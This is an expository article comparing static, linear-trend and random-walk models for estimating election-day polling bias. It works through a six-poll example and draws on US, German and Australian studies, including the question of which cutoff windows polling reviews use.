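An analyst's confidence in the estimate of −0.94 depends on τ. With τ at 1 point, the standard error of α is 0.68, much larger than the static model's 0.41, because the analyst must also estimate a slope from the same data. The 95% interval runs from −2.3 to +0.4 and includes zero, so a careful analyst would not claim that the polls had understated A. If the analyst instead estimates τ from the scatter around the line, τ is 0.69. The interval, calculated with the usual 1.96 standard errors, then runs from −1.86 to −0.02 and narrowly excludes zero. That interval is too narrow for only six polls, and one calculated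 with a method designed for small samples would include zero.

The wrong answer is also harder to notice than it was under the static model, where the errors were so scattered that a τ of 1 point looked untenable. The straight line accounts for 92% of the variation in the errors, and the scatter around it is smaller than expected for a τ of 1 point. The only clue is that the differences in the table are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, as they would be if a curve fitted better. Two positive and two negative differences are hardly enough to establish that.

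The two definitions of bias now give different estimates from the same fit. A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data, so the average error on the line is +1.67, the same as the static estimate. Under the first definition of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, the polls therefore overstated A by 1.67 points, but measured by election-day bias, they understated A by 0.94 points.

### Replacing the line with a curve

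The obvious fix is to let the trend curve. Adding a t² term in the six-poll example gives a curve that reaches −0.33 points on election day, much closer to zero. But with τ at 1 point, the standard error rises to 0.99. Each extra term makes the trend more flexible and leaves less information for estimating the bias, so a flexible curve needs many more than six polls.

Selb and colleagues studied 5,240 national polls from the eight German parliamentary elections between 1994 and 2021, with 135 polls before the first election and 1,019 before the last. The polls covered whole legislative periods, normally four years, during which support for the parties rose and fell several times, so a straight line would have fit very poorly.

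Selb and colleagues replaced it with *cubic B-splines*. A B-spline is a smooth hump that covers only part of the time axis, and a weighted sum of overlapping humps can follow almost any smooth curve. They divided each legislative period into tenths and estimated separate weights for each party and election. Because each hump is local, the curve's height near election day depends mainly on late polls, and a poll from three years earlier has little effect on it. Early polls therefore lose most of the leverage that caused the reversal in the six-poll example.

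Germany has several large parties, so two-party shares would not do. The model works with the logarithm of each party's share:

log(π_k) = log(P_k) + bias of party k + house effect + spline

where P_k is the party's share of the vote. It then divides each π_k by the sum over all the parties, so that the expected shares add up to 100%. An overestimate for one party therefore has to come with an underestimate for at least one other.

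Selb and colleagues report that the splines fitted far better than a line, and also better than a single polynomial for the whole period. The comparison is convincing evidence against a straight line over several years, but not over three weeks, when a trend has much less time to bend.

The average absolute bias on election day was about 1.5 points per party:

| | Average absolute election-day bias | Variance relative to random sampling |
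|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats | 3.2 points | 2.1 times |
| Social Democrats | 1.3 points | 2.6 times |
| Free Democrats | 1.3 points | 2.1 times |
| Greens | 0.9 points | 2.2 times |
| The Left | 0.9 points | 1.6 times |
| Other parties | 1.0 points | 3.1 times |

These are shares of the whole vote, so they are not directly comparable with the American figures. A party with 8% of the vote has less room for error than one with 35%, and the polls were least accurate for the small parties relative to their size. The Left's average bias was about 15% of its vote, compared with 5% for the Social Democrats. The variances, which are easier to compare, averaged 2.3 times what random sampling would produce, compared with about two times for the American Senate polls.

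House effects were small compared with the biases that all the German pollsters shared. In 2005, every firm greatly overestimated the Christian Democrats. Selb and colleagues suspect that similar methods lead to similar errors, or that firms adjust their figures towards one another. However, the spline cannot rule out that voters changed their minds late, because any movement after the last interviews still counts as bias.

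### Undecided voters

Tierney and Volfovsky also mention a version of the linear-trend model by Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2019), which keeps the straight line and divides up α instead. A two-party share ignores undecided voters, which amounts to assuming they will split in the same proportions as everyone else. If a fraction u of the sample is undecided, and A's share among them is θ higher than among decided voters, the poll understates A's share by u × θ. For example, if a poll has the candidates level with 10% undecided, and the undecided voters then split 70 to 30 for A, θ is 0.2 and the poll understates A's share by 2 points.

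The fraction undecided usually falls during a campaign, so Bon and his co-authors fitted a second straight line to it and extended that line to election day. They then added the estimated election-day level to the model as a possible cause of bias, and let its effect differ between years and between close and safe states. They also added a house effect for each of 39 polling organisations.

In state-level presidential polls, the average absolute election-day bias was 2.4 points in 2016, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 points in the previous three elections. The undecided term was 2.1 points in 2016, and without it the election-day bias was 1.1 points, in line with earlier years. The estimated share of undecided voters on election day was also higher in 2016, at 5.5%, compared with 3.0% to 3.8% in earlier elections. On these figures, undecided voters account for most of what was unusual about the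 2016 polls.

The estimate seems too large to take literally. Dividing 2.1 points by 5.5% gives a θ of about 0.38, so in an evenly divided state the undecided voters would have had to split about 88 to 12 for one candidate. This is a rough calculation from two averages, but such a lopsided split suggests that the term also includes other errors. Every state had some undecided voters in 2016, so an error shared by all the polls that year would look much like an effect of undecided voters. Only states with unusually many or few undecided voters offer a real way to tell the two apart.

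### Straight lines and early Senate polls

In a 2023 preprint, Chen and colleagues applied the linear-trend model to US Senate races to learn why polls fail in some elections and not in others. They gave each race its own straight line on the logit scale and set t to zero to get the bias on election day. They present it as an advantage that the model can learn from polls taken well before the vote, which most studies discard for fear of mistaking changes in opinion for polling errors.

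The published study is smaller than the preprint. It covers 6,375 polls of 318 Senate elections from 1990 to 2022, or about 20 per race, according to *Replication Data for: Electoral predictors of polling errors* (Chen, 2025). Polling errors became smaller over that period but more uniform from race to race. Until 2004, polls overstated support for frontrunners and incumbents. The study found little evidence of bias in races with female or minority candidates.

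When the trend is modelled as a straight line, the estimated bias towards frontrunners depends on when their leads shrink. If a typical lead fades over the summer and then holds steady, as in the six-poll example, the line will overshoot and make the polls look less favourable to frontrunners than they were. If the lead holds until October and then shrinks, the line will be too flat at the end and make the polls look more favourable to frontrunners than they were. Using earlier polls provides more data for each race, but it also makes the estimate depend more on the assumed shape of the trend.

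## The random-walk model: preference wandering until it meets the result

The static and linear-trend models both fix the shape of preference over time, as a flat line or a sloping one, before the analyst has looked at any polls. The random-walk model only restricts how far preference is likely to move in a single day and lets the polls determine the shape. Tierney and Volfovsky define it for each election in three lines:

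p_i = θ_{t_i} + α

θ_0 = v

θ_{t+1} ~ N( θ_t , γ² )

In the first line, a poll's expected share equals preference on the day of the poll plus a constant bias. In the second, preference on election day equals the result. In the third, preference on each earlier day differs from preference on the next day by a random step with a standard deviation of γ, the *daily step size*. If γ is 0.3 points, about 95% of daily changes are smaller than 0.6 points. Each poll has the same variance as in the other two models.

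Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical distance preference moves grows more slowly than the number of days. The variances of independent steps add, giving a variance of tγ² after t days and a standard deviation of γ√t. With γ at 0.3 points, preference is typically within 0.7 points of the result five days before the vote, within 1.3 points at 20 days, and within 2.7 points at 80 days.

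The model uses raw shares, so α is in percentage points and means the same thing whatever the result. A random walk could in principle go below 0% or above 100%, so Tierney and Volfovsky limit the expected share to that range. They report that the steps are so small that the limits only matter in the first, unsettled stage of fitting.

### Counting backwards from the result

The equations make preference in October depend on the result in November, but they don't imply that the result caused anything. A random step from 52% to 51% is as likely as one from 51% to 52%, so the same walk can run in either direction. Starting from the election is convenient because its result is known.

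A forward walk needs an assumption about where it begins. Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, used one to study the 2004 Australian election. He assumed that support for the governing Coalition was between 40% and 60% on the first day, and required the path to end on its actual share, 52.74%. A walk that runs backwards from election day does not need the assumption about the first day. Linzer (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, also ran his walk backwards, although he was forecasting and did not know the result. He reasoned that historical data help to predict where voters will end up but not the path they will take.

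Statisticians call this a *hidden Markov model*. "Markov" means that once preference on one day is known, later days add no information about the day before. (In a forward walk, earlier days likewise add no information about the day after.) "Hidden" means that the analyst sees preference only through polls, which are noisy and possibly biased measurements of it. In most applications the hidden quantity is never observed directly, but an election reveals it once, without error. Tierney and Volfovsky call this a "peek" at the hidden process.

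Tierney and Volfovsky describe the peek at the result as new because other applications rarely offer one. In election studies, however, Jackman had already tied a random walk to a known result to estimate the biases of five polling firms. He warned that without this anchor "the model unravels", because one cannot then estimate both the level of support and the biases. Tierney and Volfovsky add estimates of one shared bias and one excess variance for each of many elections, so that they can compare the walk directly with the static and linear-trend models.

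### Priors and fitting

Each race has its own α, τ² and γ, and as in the linear-trend model, a hierarchical prior connects the races:

α_r ~ N( μ_α , σ_α² )

τ_r² ~ N⁺( 0 , σ_τ² )

γ_r ~ N⁺( 0 , σ_γ² )

The first two lines have the same form as in the model of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, and the third replaces that model's slope. When a race has few polls, the estimates of its daily step size and bias therefore depend partly on the other races.

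The average bias, μ_α, has a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The spread of biases between races, σ_α, has a half-normal prior with a scale of 20 points, which is loose enough to have little influence. The prior for τ² is also so loose that an excess standard deviation of 15 points would be unremarkable. The prior for σ_γ has a scale of 1 point, which Tierney and Volfovsky chose to make daily changes of more than 2 points very unlikely. This still permits a lot of movement. If γ were 1 point, preference would typically be 10 points away from the result a hundred days before the vote. Jackman used a similar prior, which made every daily step size between 0 and 1 point equally likely.

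Tierney and Volfovsky fit the model with Stan, a program for Bayesian simulation that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The program draws α and the sum θ_t + α, then subtracts to recover θ_t. The polls measure this sum, so it is well determined on any day with plenty of polling. The polls alone can't separate α from θ_t, because the model fits them equally well if α rises by a point and preference falls by a point on every day of polling. Even so, the full set of estimates took several days on a computing cluster at Duke University, according to the replication notes copied on kandi's *polling_errors_replication* page.

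### How much one poll counts

If τ and γ are known and sampling variance is negligible, the estimate of the bias follows from a short calculation. Take a single poll from day t. The difference between preference on that day and the result, θ_t − v, is the sum of t independent steps, so it has a mean of zero and a variance of tγ². The poll adds its own variance, τ². Therefore

y ~ N( v + α , τ² + tγ² )

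The poll's observed error measures the bias, as it did in the static model, but with an additional variance that grows with every day between the poll and the vote. If α has a normal prior with standard deviation σ_α, the weight on the observed error is

w = σ_α² / ( σ_α² + τ² + tγ² )

and the rest of the weight, 1 − w, goes to the prior mean. The following table gives w when τ is 1 point and σ_α is 2 points:

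| Day of the poll | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

In the first column, preference never changes, so a poll 5 points above the result gives the static model's estimate of 4 points whenever it was taken. If preference moves by 0.3 points a day, the same poll on day 80 gives an estimate of only 1.6 points, because 80 days of movement could easily have produced a 5-point gap.

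### Why early polls repeat each other

The errors of polls taken at different times are related, so it would be wrong to weight each poll by 1/(τ² + tγ²) and take the average. Preference on day 60 differs from the result by the sum of the last 60 steps, and preference on day 80 differs from it by the same 60 steps plus the 20 before them. If A lost 3 points during October, polls from both days were too high by those 3 points, and averaging them does not remove that error.

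The covariance between two polls is the variance of the steps they share. Polls from days t_i and t_j share all the steps after the later poll, and the number of these is the smaller of t_i and t_j. The whole covariance matrix is therefore

Σ = τ²I + γ²M, where M_ij = min(t_i, t_j)

The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each poll has its own independent noise. With τ at 1 point and γ at 0.3, the polls from days 80 and 60 have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation between the polls from days 80 and 5 is only 0.13, because they share five steps of the walk.

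Write e for the column of observed errors and **1** for a column of ones. Without a prior on α, the best estimate minimises (e − α**1**)′Σ⁻¹(e − α**1**), and setting the derivative to zero gives

α̂ = **1**′Σ⁻¹e / **1**′Σ⁻¹**1**, with variance 1 / **1**′Σ⁻¹**1**

The estimate is a weighted average of the observed errors. If γ is zero, Σ is τ²I and all the weights are equal, so the estimate is the same plain average as in the static model, with standard error τ/√n.

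The case of two polls shows what the weights depend on. If the later poll is from day s and the earlier one from day t, the earlier poll's weight is

τ² / ( 2τ² + (t − s)γ² )

The weights in this formula depend only on the gap between the polls. Polls from days 10 and 5 get the same weights as polls from days 80 and 75, about 41% for the earlier poll and 59% for the later one when γ is 0.3. Movement after both polls affects them equally, so it doesn't change the weights, but it adds uncertainty to the estimate that no choice of weights can remove.

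### The six polls under the random-walk model

We can work out the weights for the six-poll example by hand, starting from the earliest poll and moving towards the election. Let τ be 1 point and γ be 0.3 points, so each day adds 0.09 squared points of variance.

The poll from day 80 was 5 points above the result, with a variance of 1. By day 60, 20 days of possible movement have raised the variance of this figure to 2.8. The poll from day 60 was 4 points above the result and has a variance of only 1, so it gets 2.8/3.8 of the weight, or 74%. The combined estimate is 4.26 points, with a variance of 0.74. By day 40, the variance has risen by another 1.8, and the next poll gets 72% of the weight. These two steps, adding variance for the days that have passed and then averaging in the next poll, repeat until day 5.

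| Day | Observed error | Running estimate | Final weight | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +5 | +5.00 | 0.4% | 54.3% |
| 60 | +4 | +4.26 | 1% | 53.4% |
| 40 | +1 | +1.92 | 4% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 0 | +0.55 | 13% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 0 | +0.21 | 30% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 0 | +0.10 | 52% | 50.0% |

The estimated bias is +0.10 points. After the last poll, the variance is 0.52, and five more days of possible movement raise it to 0.97, giving a standard error of 0.98. The 95% interval runs from −1.8 to +2.0. (Jackman points out that his model is essentially a Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a moving target from noisy observations. The procedure in the table is a small example of one.)

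The last column is the model's estimate of preference using all six polls and the result. It shows the early lead fading and then levelling off, a pattern that neither a constant nor a straight line could fit. Of the three models, only this one estimates a bias close to zero, which is the natural interpretation when three late polls match the result. Its bias estimate is also the least certain. The standard error was smaller for the static model (0.41) and the linear-trend model (0.68) because both rule out most of the ways preference could have moved.

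Each weight in the table is a product of positive fractions, so no poll can have a negative weight. For given values of γ and τ, an early poll that is good for A can only raise the estimated bias towards A, so the reversal that affected the linear-trend model cannot occur. The estimate still depends on the order of the polls. Reversing the six errors, so that the late polls are the inaccurate ones, raises it from +0.10 to +3.9.

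If an analyst weighted the polls by their individual variances and ignored the covariances created by the shared steps, the three earliest polls would get 24% of the weight instead of 5%. The estimated bias would be +0.70, and its standard error would appear to be 0.70.

### What the early polls are good for

Dropping the three earliest polls, which are half the data, changes the estimated bias from +0.10 to zero and the standard error from 0.98 to 0.99. These polls therefore contribute almost nothing to the estimate if γ is known. But the analyst also has to estimate γ, and the early polls matter a great deal for that.

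| Daily step size (γ) | Weight on the last three polls | Estimated bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +1.67 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 70% | +0.90 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 88% | +0.30 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 95% | +0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 99% | +0.02 | 1.39 |

With τ at 1 point and the bias unknown, a daily step size of about 0.37 points makes the six polls most probable. The evidence is weak, since anything from roughly 0.2 to 0.9 fits acceptably, but it is enough to exclude the top two rows of the table, where the estimated bias is largest. The last three polls are identical, so an analyst who used only those would estimate γ as zero, meaning that preference does not move, and the standard error of the bias would be only 0.58. Including the early polls rightly makes the analyst less confident about the bias, because they show that A's support could change by several points in a few weeks.

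The election result helps little in estimating γ. Without prior information about the bias, a gap between the last polls and the result could be due entirely to bias, whatever its size, so only differences between polls provide information about how fast preference moves. Six polls from one race leave a wide range of possible values for γ, which is one reason to pool many elections, as Tierney and Volfovsky do.

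An analyst can also choose γ in advance. Ellis (2017), in *State-space modelling of the Australian 2007 federal election*, began with a daily step of 0.25 points, taken from someone else's rough model of the 2016 US presidential race. He later estimated the step size from the data. For the six polls, choosing 0.25 would be fairly harmless, but choosing 0.1 would produce a bias of almost a point.

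### A swing after the last poll

The last step of the calculation in the six-poll table adds variance for the days after the last poll but leaves the estimate unchanged. The estimated bias is therefore always the level of the polls on the day of the last one, smoothed using the earlier polls, minus the result. If A had won 48% instead of 50%, every observed error would have been 2 points larger and the estimated bias would have been +2.10, whether the polls had been 2 points too high throughout or A had lost 2 points in the final four days.

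In Jackman's results for 2004, for example, Newspoll's final poll put the Coalition at 50%, 2.7 points below the result, and the model's estimate of the firm's bias was about the same size. He notes that the other firms' estimated biases also roughly matched the errors in their final polls. Nielsen was a partial exception. Its final poll was 1.3 points too high, but its estimated bias was −1.1 because it had mostly understated the Coalition earlier in the campaign.

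His intervals also show that much of the uncertainty was common to all five firms. Their average bias was −2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to −1.2. That interval is 3.1 points wide, while those for individual firms were between 3.1 and 3.8 points wide. If the uncertainties had been independent, averaging the firms would have cut the width by more than half. The polls showed quite clearly how the firms differed from each other, but the estimate of their shared bias depended on one comparison with the election result.

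More polling does not remove this kind of uncertainty. Nielsen conducted 42 polls between the previous Australian election and the one in 2007. If each had 1,000 respondents, together they would measure a fixed quantity to within about half a point. But Jackman's interval for Nielsen's bias, published in a 2009 book and reproduced by Ellis, ran from −0.8 to +2.5. Most of the 42 polls were too far from either election to be checked against a result.

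A late poll reduces uncertainty about bias far more than an additional early poll does. In the six-poll example, ten more polls on day 5 would lower the standard error from 0.98 to 0.73, while one more poll on the day before the election would lower it to 0.75. Even an unlimited number of polls on day 5 could not bring it below 0.67, the typical movement in preference over five days.

Cademartori (2026), in *Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty*, suggests describing such cases by how much the uncertainty about one quantity would shrink if another, unobserved quantity became known. Here the unobserved quantity would be preference on day 5. Knowing it exactly would reduce the standard error of the bias from 0.98 to 0.72, so the last five days account for nearly half of the variance.

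A prior on α lets the model divide a final gap between bias and late movement, but the assumed variances determine the proportions. Suppose α has a prior standard deviation of 2 points. Of the 2.10-point gap that appears when A wins only 48%, the model assigns about 1.7 points to bias, 0.2 to movement in the last five days, and 0.2 to noise in the polls. It would split a gap of any other size in the same ratio, so it would attribute about four-fifths of the gap to bias even if A's support had collapsed in the last weekend. It does at least report a wide interval, which the static model would not have done after three late polls that agreed.

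### Bias that changes during the campaign

The model has one constant α for each election, so it counts any gradual change in the polls as a change in preference. There is good evidence that this can be a mistake. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, compared ordinary polls from the 2012 US presidential campaign with panels that interviewed the same people repeatedly. After events such as the first debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, the mix of people answering the polls changed more than voting intentions did. When Romney seemed to surge, Republicans had become keener to take part and Democrats less so. According to Gelman's summary in *dont believe the bounce* (2016), changes in who responded explained two-thirds of the apparent swings, and fewer than 2% of respondents changed their preference in the final month.

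A random walk would follow such a swing closely, so the swing would look like a real change in voter preference. It would affect the estimated bias less than the estimated path of preference, because α is defined as the error on election day and its estimate depends mostly on the last few polls. If the mix of respondents returns to normal by then, the estimate of α may be about right even though the estimated path is wrong. However, the false movement inflates γ, which makes the interval for α wider than it should be. A change in who responds during the last week would be worse, because it would affect the polls that most influence the estimate of α.

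Poll shares alone cannot separate a drifting bias from a drifting preference, but differences between pollsters can help. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* describes the 2020 version of *The Economist*'s forecasting model, which includes a second bias that changes from day to day. This bias applies to only some pollsters, depending on how they weight their samples. If only one group of polls swings after a debate, the swing probably comes from a change in who responded rather than a change in preference. The bias also tends to return to zero, while the random walk has no level to return to. The 2024 version dropped the drifting bias and added a term for polls sponsored by a political party.

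A changing mix of pollsters can cause the same confusion without any single firm's bias changing. In Jackman's data, differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variation among 66 polls. With a single α, such differences go into τ² as long as every firm polls throughout the campaign. But if firms whose polls favour A do most of the early polling and other firms take over in October, A will appear to lose support. Tierney and Volfovsky say that an analyst could split α into separate terms for each firm or method, but that this would leave less data to estimate each one.

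### Normal steps and undecided voters

Tierney and Volfovsky write that their model is flexible enough to recover the structure of the simpler ones when the simpler assumptions hold. This is exactly true of the static model but only roughly true of the linear-trend model. In the earlier example, where A's support fell steadily from 55% to 50%, the linear-trend model gave a bias of zero, the static model gave +2.2 points, and the random-walk model, with γ at 0.3, gives +0.67 points. The random walk's next step is equally likely to go up or down, however long the decline has lasted, so the model predicts no further fall after the last poll and attributes part of the remaining decline to bias. The error is smaller than the standard error of 0.98 points, and polls closer to the vote would reduce it.

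The model also assumes that the steps follow a normal distribution with the same γ throughout the campaign. This causes trouble if preference normally moves by 0.1 points a day and then drops by 3 points overnight after a scandal. Such a drop is practically impossible with so small a γ, so the estimate of γ rises, to around 0.35 points if the campaign lasts 80 days. The model then allows for far too much movement on the 79 quiet days. If the scandal broke in August, the September and October polls get less weight than they deserve. Another problem arises over long periods, because the variance tγ² grows without limit. With γ at 0.3, preference a year before the vote would typically be almost 6 points away from the result, and nothing in the model pulls it back towards a normal level. Finding out whether real campaigns contain such jumps, or such a pull, requires evidence about voters that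 the model does not provide.

Undecided voters pose a different difficulty, because all three models in effect split them in the same proportions as decided voters. If they make up their minds gradually during the campaign, the poll shares shift and the random walk tracks them. If they decide in the polling booth, their choice looks like bias in the polls.

The number of voters who decide so late varies between elections. Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2019), in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, found that the undecided share in national polls did not fall in the final week of the 2016 campaign, although it had in earlier presidential campaigns. An unusually large number of voters therefore still had to choose after the last interviews. Linzer notes that if late deciders favour one candidate, his forecasts will contain a systematic error, but he found no sign of this in 2008.

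Tierney and Volfovsky suggest giving undecided and third-party voters their own random walks, with the undecided share fixed at zero on election day. The election result would then be an observation of all these shares at once. They consider this feasible but difficult, because a random walk at 2% or 3% can easily fall below zero and many polls do not publish the number of undecided voters.

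## Choosing the cutoff day, and what the models find in real polls

All three models need a cutoff day, T. A larger T provides more polls but includes older ones, taken when voters may have thought differently. In Tierney and Volfovsky's data on US elections, about 19% of the polls from the last 100 days come from the final 7 days and 43% from the final 21. If the polls were spread evenly, those shares would be 7% and 21%. A short window therefore keeps more polls than its length suggests, though using only the final week still discards about four in five.

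A short window can also exclude whole races. AAPOR counted 200 contests with at least one poll during the 2024 election cycle, but only 95 with a poll in the last two weeks. Among House races, the number fell from 100 to 20. The excluded races are mostly ones that pollsters rarely cover, and polls may be least accurate there. In the last two weeks of the 2024 presidential race, polls missed the lead by an average of 2.3 points in the seven swing states and 4.3 points in the other states. A short window may therefore make polling in general look more accurate than it is.

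### More polls or less movement

The random-walk model's formulas show what a long window does to the static estimate. Suppose preference really does wander, with daily step size γ, but the analyst uses the static model and averages the n polls inside the cutoff. The error of that average has the variance

( nτ² + γ² Σ_i Σ_j min(t_i, t_j) ) / n²

The first term, divided by n², shrinks with every extra poll. The second grows as the polls get older. The static model's own standard error, τ/√n, includes only the first. With the dates of the six-poll example and τ at 1 point, the figures are:

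| Cutoff day (T) | Polls | Standard error the static model reports | Typical error if γ = 0.1 | Typical error if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 60 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 80 | 6 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.42 |

If preference moves by 0.3 points a day, the best cutoffs are 10 and 20 days. By day 80 the typical error is more than three times the error calculated from the static model. If preference moves by only 0.1 points a day, any cutoff from 40 to 80 days does about equally well, and 20 days is slightly too short. The right cutoff depends on how fast preference moves, which the analyst doesn't know in advance and which varies from race to race.

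With the correct γ and all six polls, the random-walk model has a typical error of 0.57 points in the calm race and 0.98 in the volatile one. For these polls, the static model at its best cutoff is nearly as accurate, with errors of 0.60 and 1.03. The advantage of the random-walk model is that nobody has to choose a good cutoff, because the model estimates γ from the polls and weights them accordingly.

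### The windows that reviews use

The shortest window commonly used to judge poll accuracy is the last week before the election. Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space* (2018), collected 30,916 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries but judged accuracy using only the 1,339 from the final seven days, which covered 220 elections in 32 countries. Most other reviews use polls from the last two or three weeks, and several reviews of the 2026 midterms have no fixed window.

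| Review | Elections | Polls included |
|---|---|---|
| Jennings and Wlezien | National elections, 1942–2017 | Final 7 days |
| AAPOR's review of 2016 | US, 2016 | Final 13 days |
| AAPOR's review of 2024 | US, 2024 | Final 13 days, which it counts as 14 |
| Shirani-Mehr and colleagues | US state-level races, 1998–2014 | Final 21 days |
| Morris | US, 2026 | Final 21 days |
| Keeter | US, 2026 | Final averages from three poll aggregators |
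| Rothschild | US House vote, 2026 | Final average from one aggregator |
| Stevenson | Six US Senate races, 2026 | Each firm's final poll |

The two AAPOR windows are the same length. The 2024 review covered polls that finished between October 23 and November 5. It called this a 14-day window, but October 23 was 13 days before the vote, so T is 13. AAPOR says it chose this window because earlier task forces had used it and because it balances "freshness and sample size". Keeping the same window also lets AAPOR compare elections, although voters' preferences may have shifted more in the last two weeks of some elections than of others.

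Reviews also date polls differently. Jennings and Wlezien use the middle day of the interviews, while AAPOR and Shirani-Mehr and colleagues use the last day. A poll with interviews from October 20 to 30 is dated October 25 under the first rule and October 30 under the second, and this difference can move it into or out of a one-week window.

A rule based on each firm's final poll has no cutoff day, so the polls being compared can differ greatly in age. Morris's last national poll before the 2026 midterms finished on October 19, 15 days before the vote. It falls inside his own three-week window, but AAPOR's rule would have excluded it. In a final polling average, the aggregator decides how quickly an old poll loses weight, and readers see only the result.

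These choices can change the estimated bias a good deal. Earlier AAPOR reports found that national polls in 2000 overstated the Republican lead by 1.1 points. The 2024 task force put the error for the same election at 3.3 points, largely because it counted every poll from the final two weeks instead of only the last poll from a limited set of firms.

In 2024 the window made almost no difference:

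| Polls finishing in the last | Number of polls | Average absolute error on the lead | Average signed error, towards the Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 611 | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 7 days | 334 | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 3 days | 179 | 3.3 points | 2.5 points |

AAPOR attributes the slight fall in the signed error to late deciders and turnout patterns becoming clearer. A change of 0.2 points on the lead, or 0.1 on a candidate's share, is too small to need an explanation, particularly as the mix of races also changed. When the task force examined interviews with individual respondents, it relaxed its two-week rule and accepted polls from all of October, because some firms had finished just outside the two weeks and the overall figures had barely moved that month. This was sensible, but it relied on already knowing that the race was stable.

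The polling window seems to have mattered little for the national House vote in 2026 as well. Morris's three-week average had the Democrats ahead by about 9 points, and the final average that Rothschild cites, from Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, had them ahead by 8.9. Rothschild reports an error of roughly 4 points and Morris one of about 5, mainly because the projected Democratic margin grew from 13 to 14 points as more votes were counted between the two articles.

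### The case for three weeks

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues chose a three-week cutoff to limit the effect of changing attitudes, and they checked the choice on a second set of 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of 314 state-level races between 2004 and 2012. For each day, they calculated the root-mean-square error of all polls that finished within three days of it. Errors were larger early in the campaign but then levelled off, and polls a month before the election were about as accurate as polls a week before. They concluded that changing attitudes were probably not the main cause of the errors in the final weeks, and that most of those errors came from reaching the wrong people or from some people refusing to answer.

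The argument works better for the average race than for any particular one. For example, polls in one race could be 4 points too high for candidate A a month before the vote and exactly right a week before, while in a second race the same errors come in the opposite order. The root-mean-square error across the two races would be 2.8 points on both days, so a chart of it would be flat even though the polls moved by 4 points in each race.

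The flat line also leaves room for ordinary drift. Under the random-walk model, the mean squared error of polls on day t is the average squared bias, plus the variance of the polls, plus tγ². With γ at 0.3 points, the last term grows by 23 × 0.09, or 2.1 squared points, between a week and a month before the vote. If the typical error a week out is 3.5 points, the typical error a month out is then

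√(3.5² + 2.1) = 3.8 points

Preference would typically have moved by 1.4 points over those 23 days, but the error would have risen by only 0.3 points, because errors from separate causes add as squares. A rise that small is easy to miss on a chart whose axis runs to 8 points. The calculation also supports part of what Shirani-Mehr and colleagues concluded, since even a month before the vote, movement would account for less than a fifth of the squared error. Movement may still matter when estimating the bias in a single race to within a point.

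Jennings and Wlezien found a clearer improvement over time. In 286 elections with polls going back at least 200 days, the average absolute error on a party's share was about 3 points 50 days before the vote and under 2 points on election eve. Their comparison starts earlier and ends later than the flat line, so the two results don't contradict each other. They also averaged all the polls from each day before measuring the error, and more polls come out as an election approaches, so some of the improvement comes from averaging away more noise. Most of their elections were also outside the United States, and many had several large parties.

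Three weeks is a reasonable convention for measuring how far polls usually miss. Whether it suits a particular race depends on what happened in that race, and we can learn very little about that from the error by day averaged over hundreds of races.

### The six polls at four cutoffs

In the six-poll example, candidate A's lead fades between day 80 and day 40 and the last three polls match the result. Moving the cutoff back adds the early polls one at a time, and the estimated bias, in points, changes as follows (with τ at 1 point and, for the random walk, γ at 0.3):

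| Cutoff day (T) | Polls | Static | Linear trend | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 4 | +0.25 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| 60 | 5 | +1.00 | −0.88 | +0.09 |
| 80 | 6 | +1.67 | −0.94 | +0.10 |

With a 20-day cutoff the models agree exactly, so an analyst who tried only that cutoff would not see that they can differ. With an 80-day cutoff the static and linear-trend estimates are 2.6 points apart and have opposite signs, because the trend line must slope to fit the early polls and then overshoots at the end.

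As T goes from 20 to 80, the static model's standard error falls from 0.58 to 0.41 and the linear-trend model's falls from 1.22 to 0.68, so both models' estimates look more precise even as they move away from zero. The random-walk model's standard error stays at 0.98 or 0.99, and the additional polls don't move its estimate much.

### Sixty cutoffs on real races

Tierney and Volfovsky ran the same kind of comparison on real elections. Their state-level presidential polls came from a collection by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues for 2004 to 2012, and from polls *The Economist* had gathered for its forecasts for 2016 and 2020. Their Senate polls, for 1992 to 2020, came from a forecasting project by Chen, Garnett and Montgomery. They used only polls from the last 100 days before each election because the oldest presidential data went back no further, and they thought a longer window was extremely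 unlikely to change their results.

They fitted each model 60 times, setting T to every day from 1 to 50 and then to every fifth day up to 100. From each fit they took the election-day bias, converted to percentage points for the linear-trend model. A positive bias means that the polls overstated support for the Republican. They also took the *excess margin of error*, 2τ, which is roughly the margin of error a poll would still have with an unlimited sample.

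In Pennsylvania in 2008, the most striking case, many early polls showed strong Republican support, and the polls swung widely during the last 100 days. As the window grew to include these polls, the static model began to estimate a significant bias towards the Republican, while the linear-trend model estimated a significant bias towards the Democrat. Someone using the static model would advise pollsters to look for missing Democrats, while someone using the linear-trend model would advise them to look for missing Republicans. Both models' estimates of excess variance also became much larger. The random-walk model's estimates of bias and excess variance stayed about the same at every cutoff.

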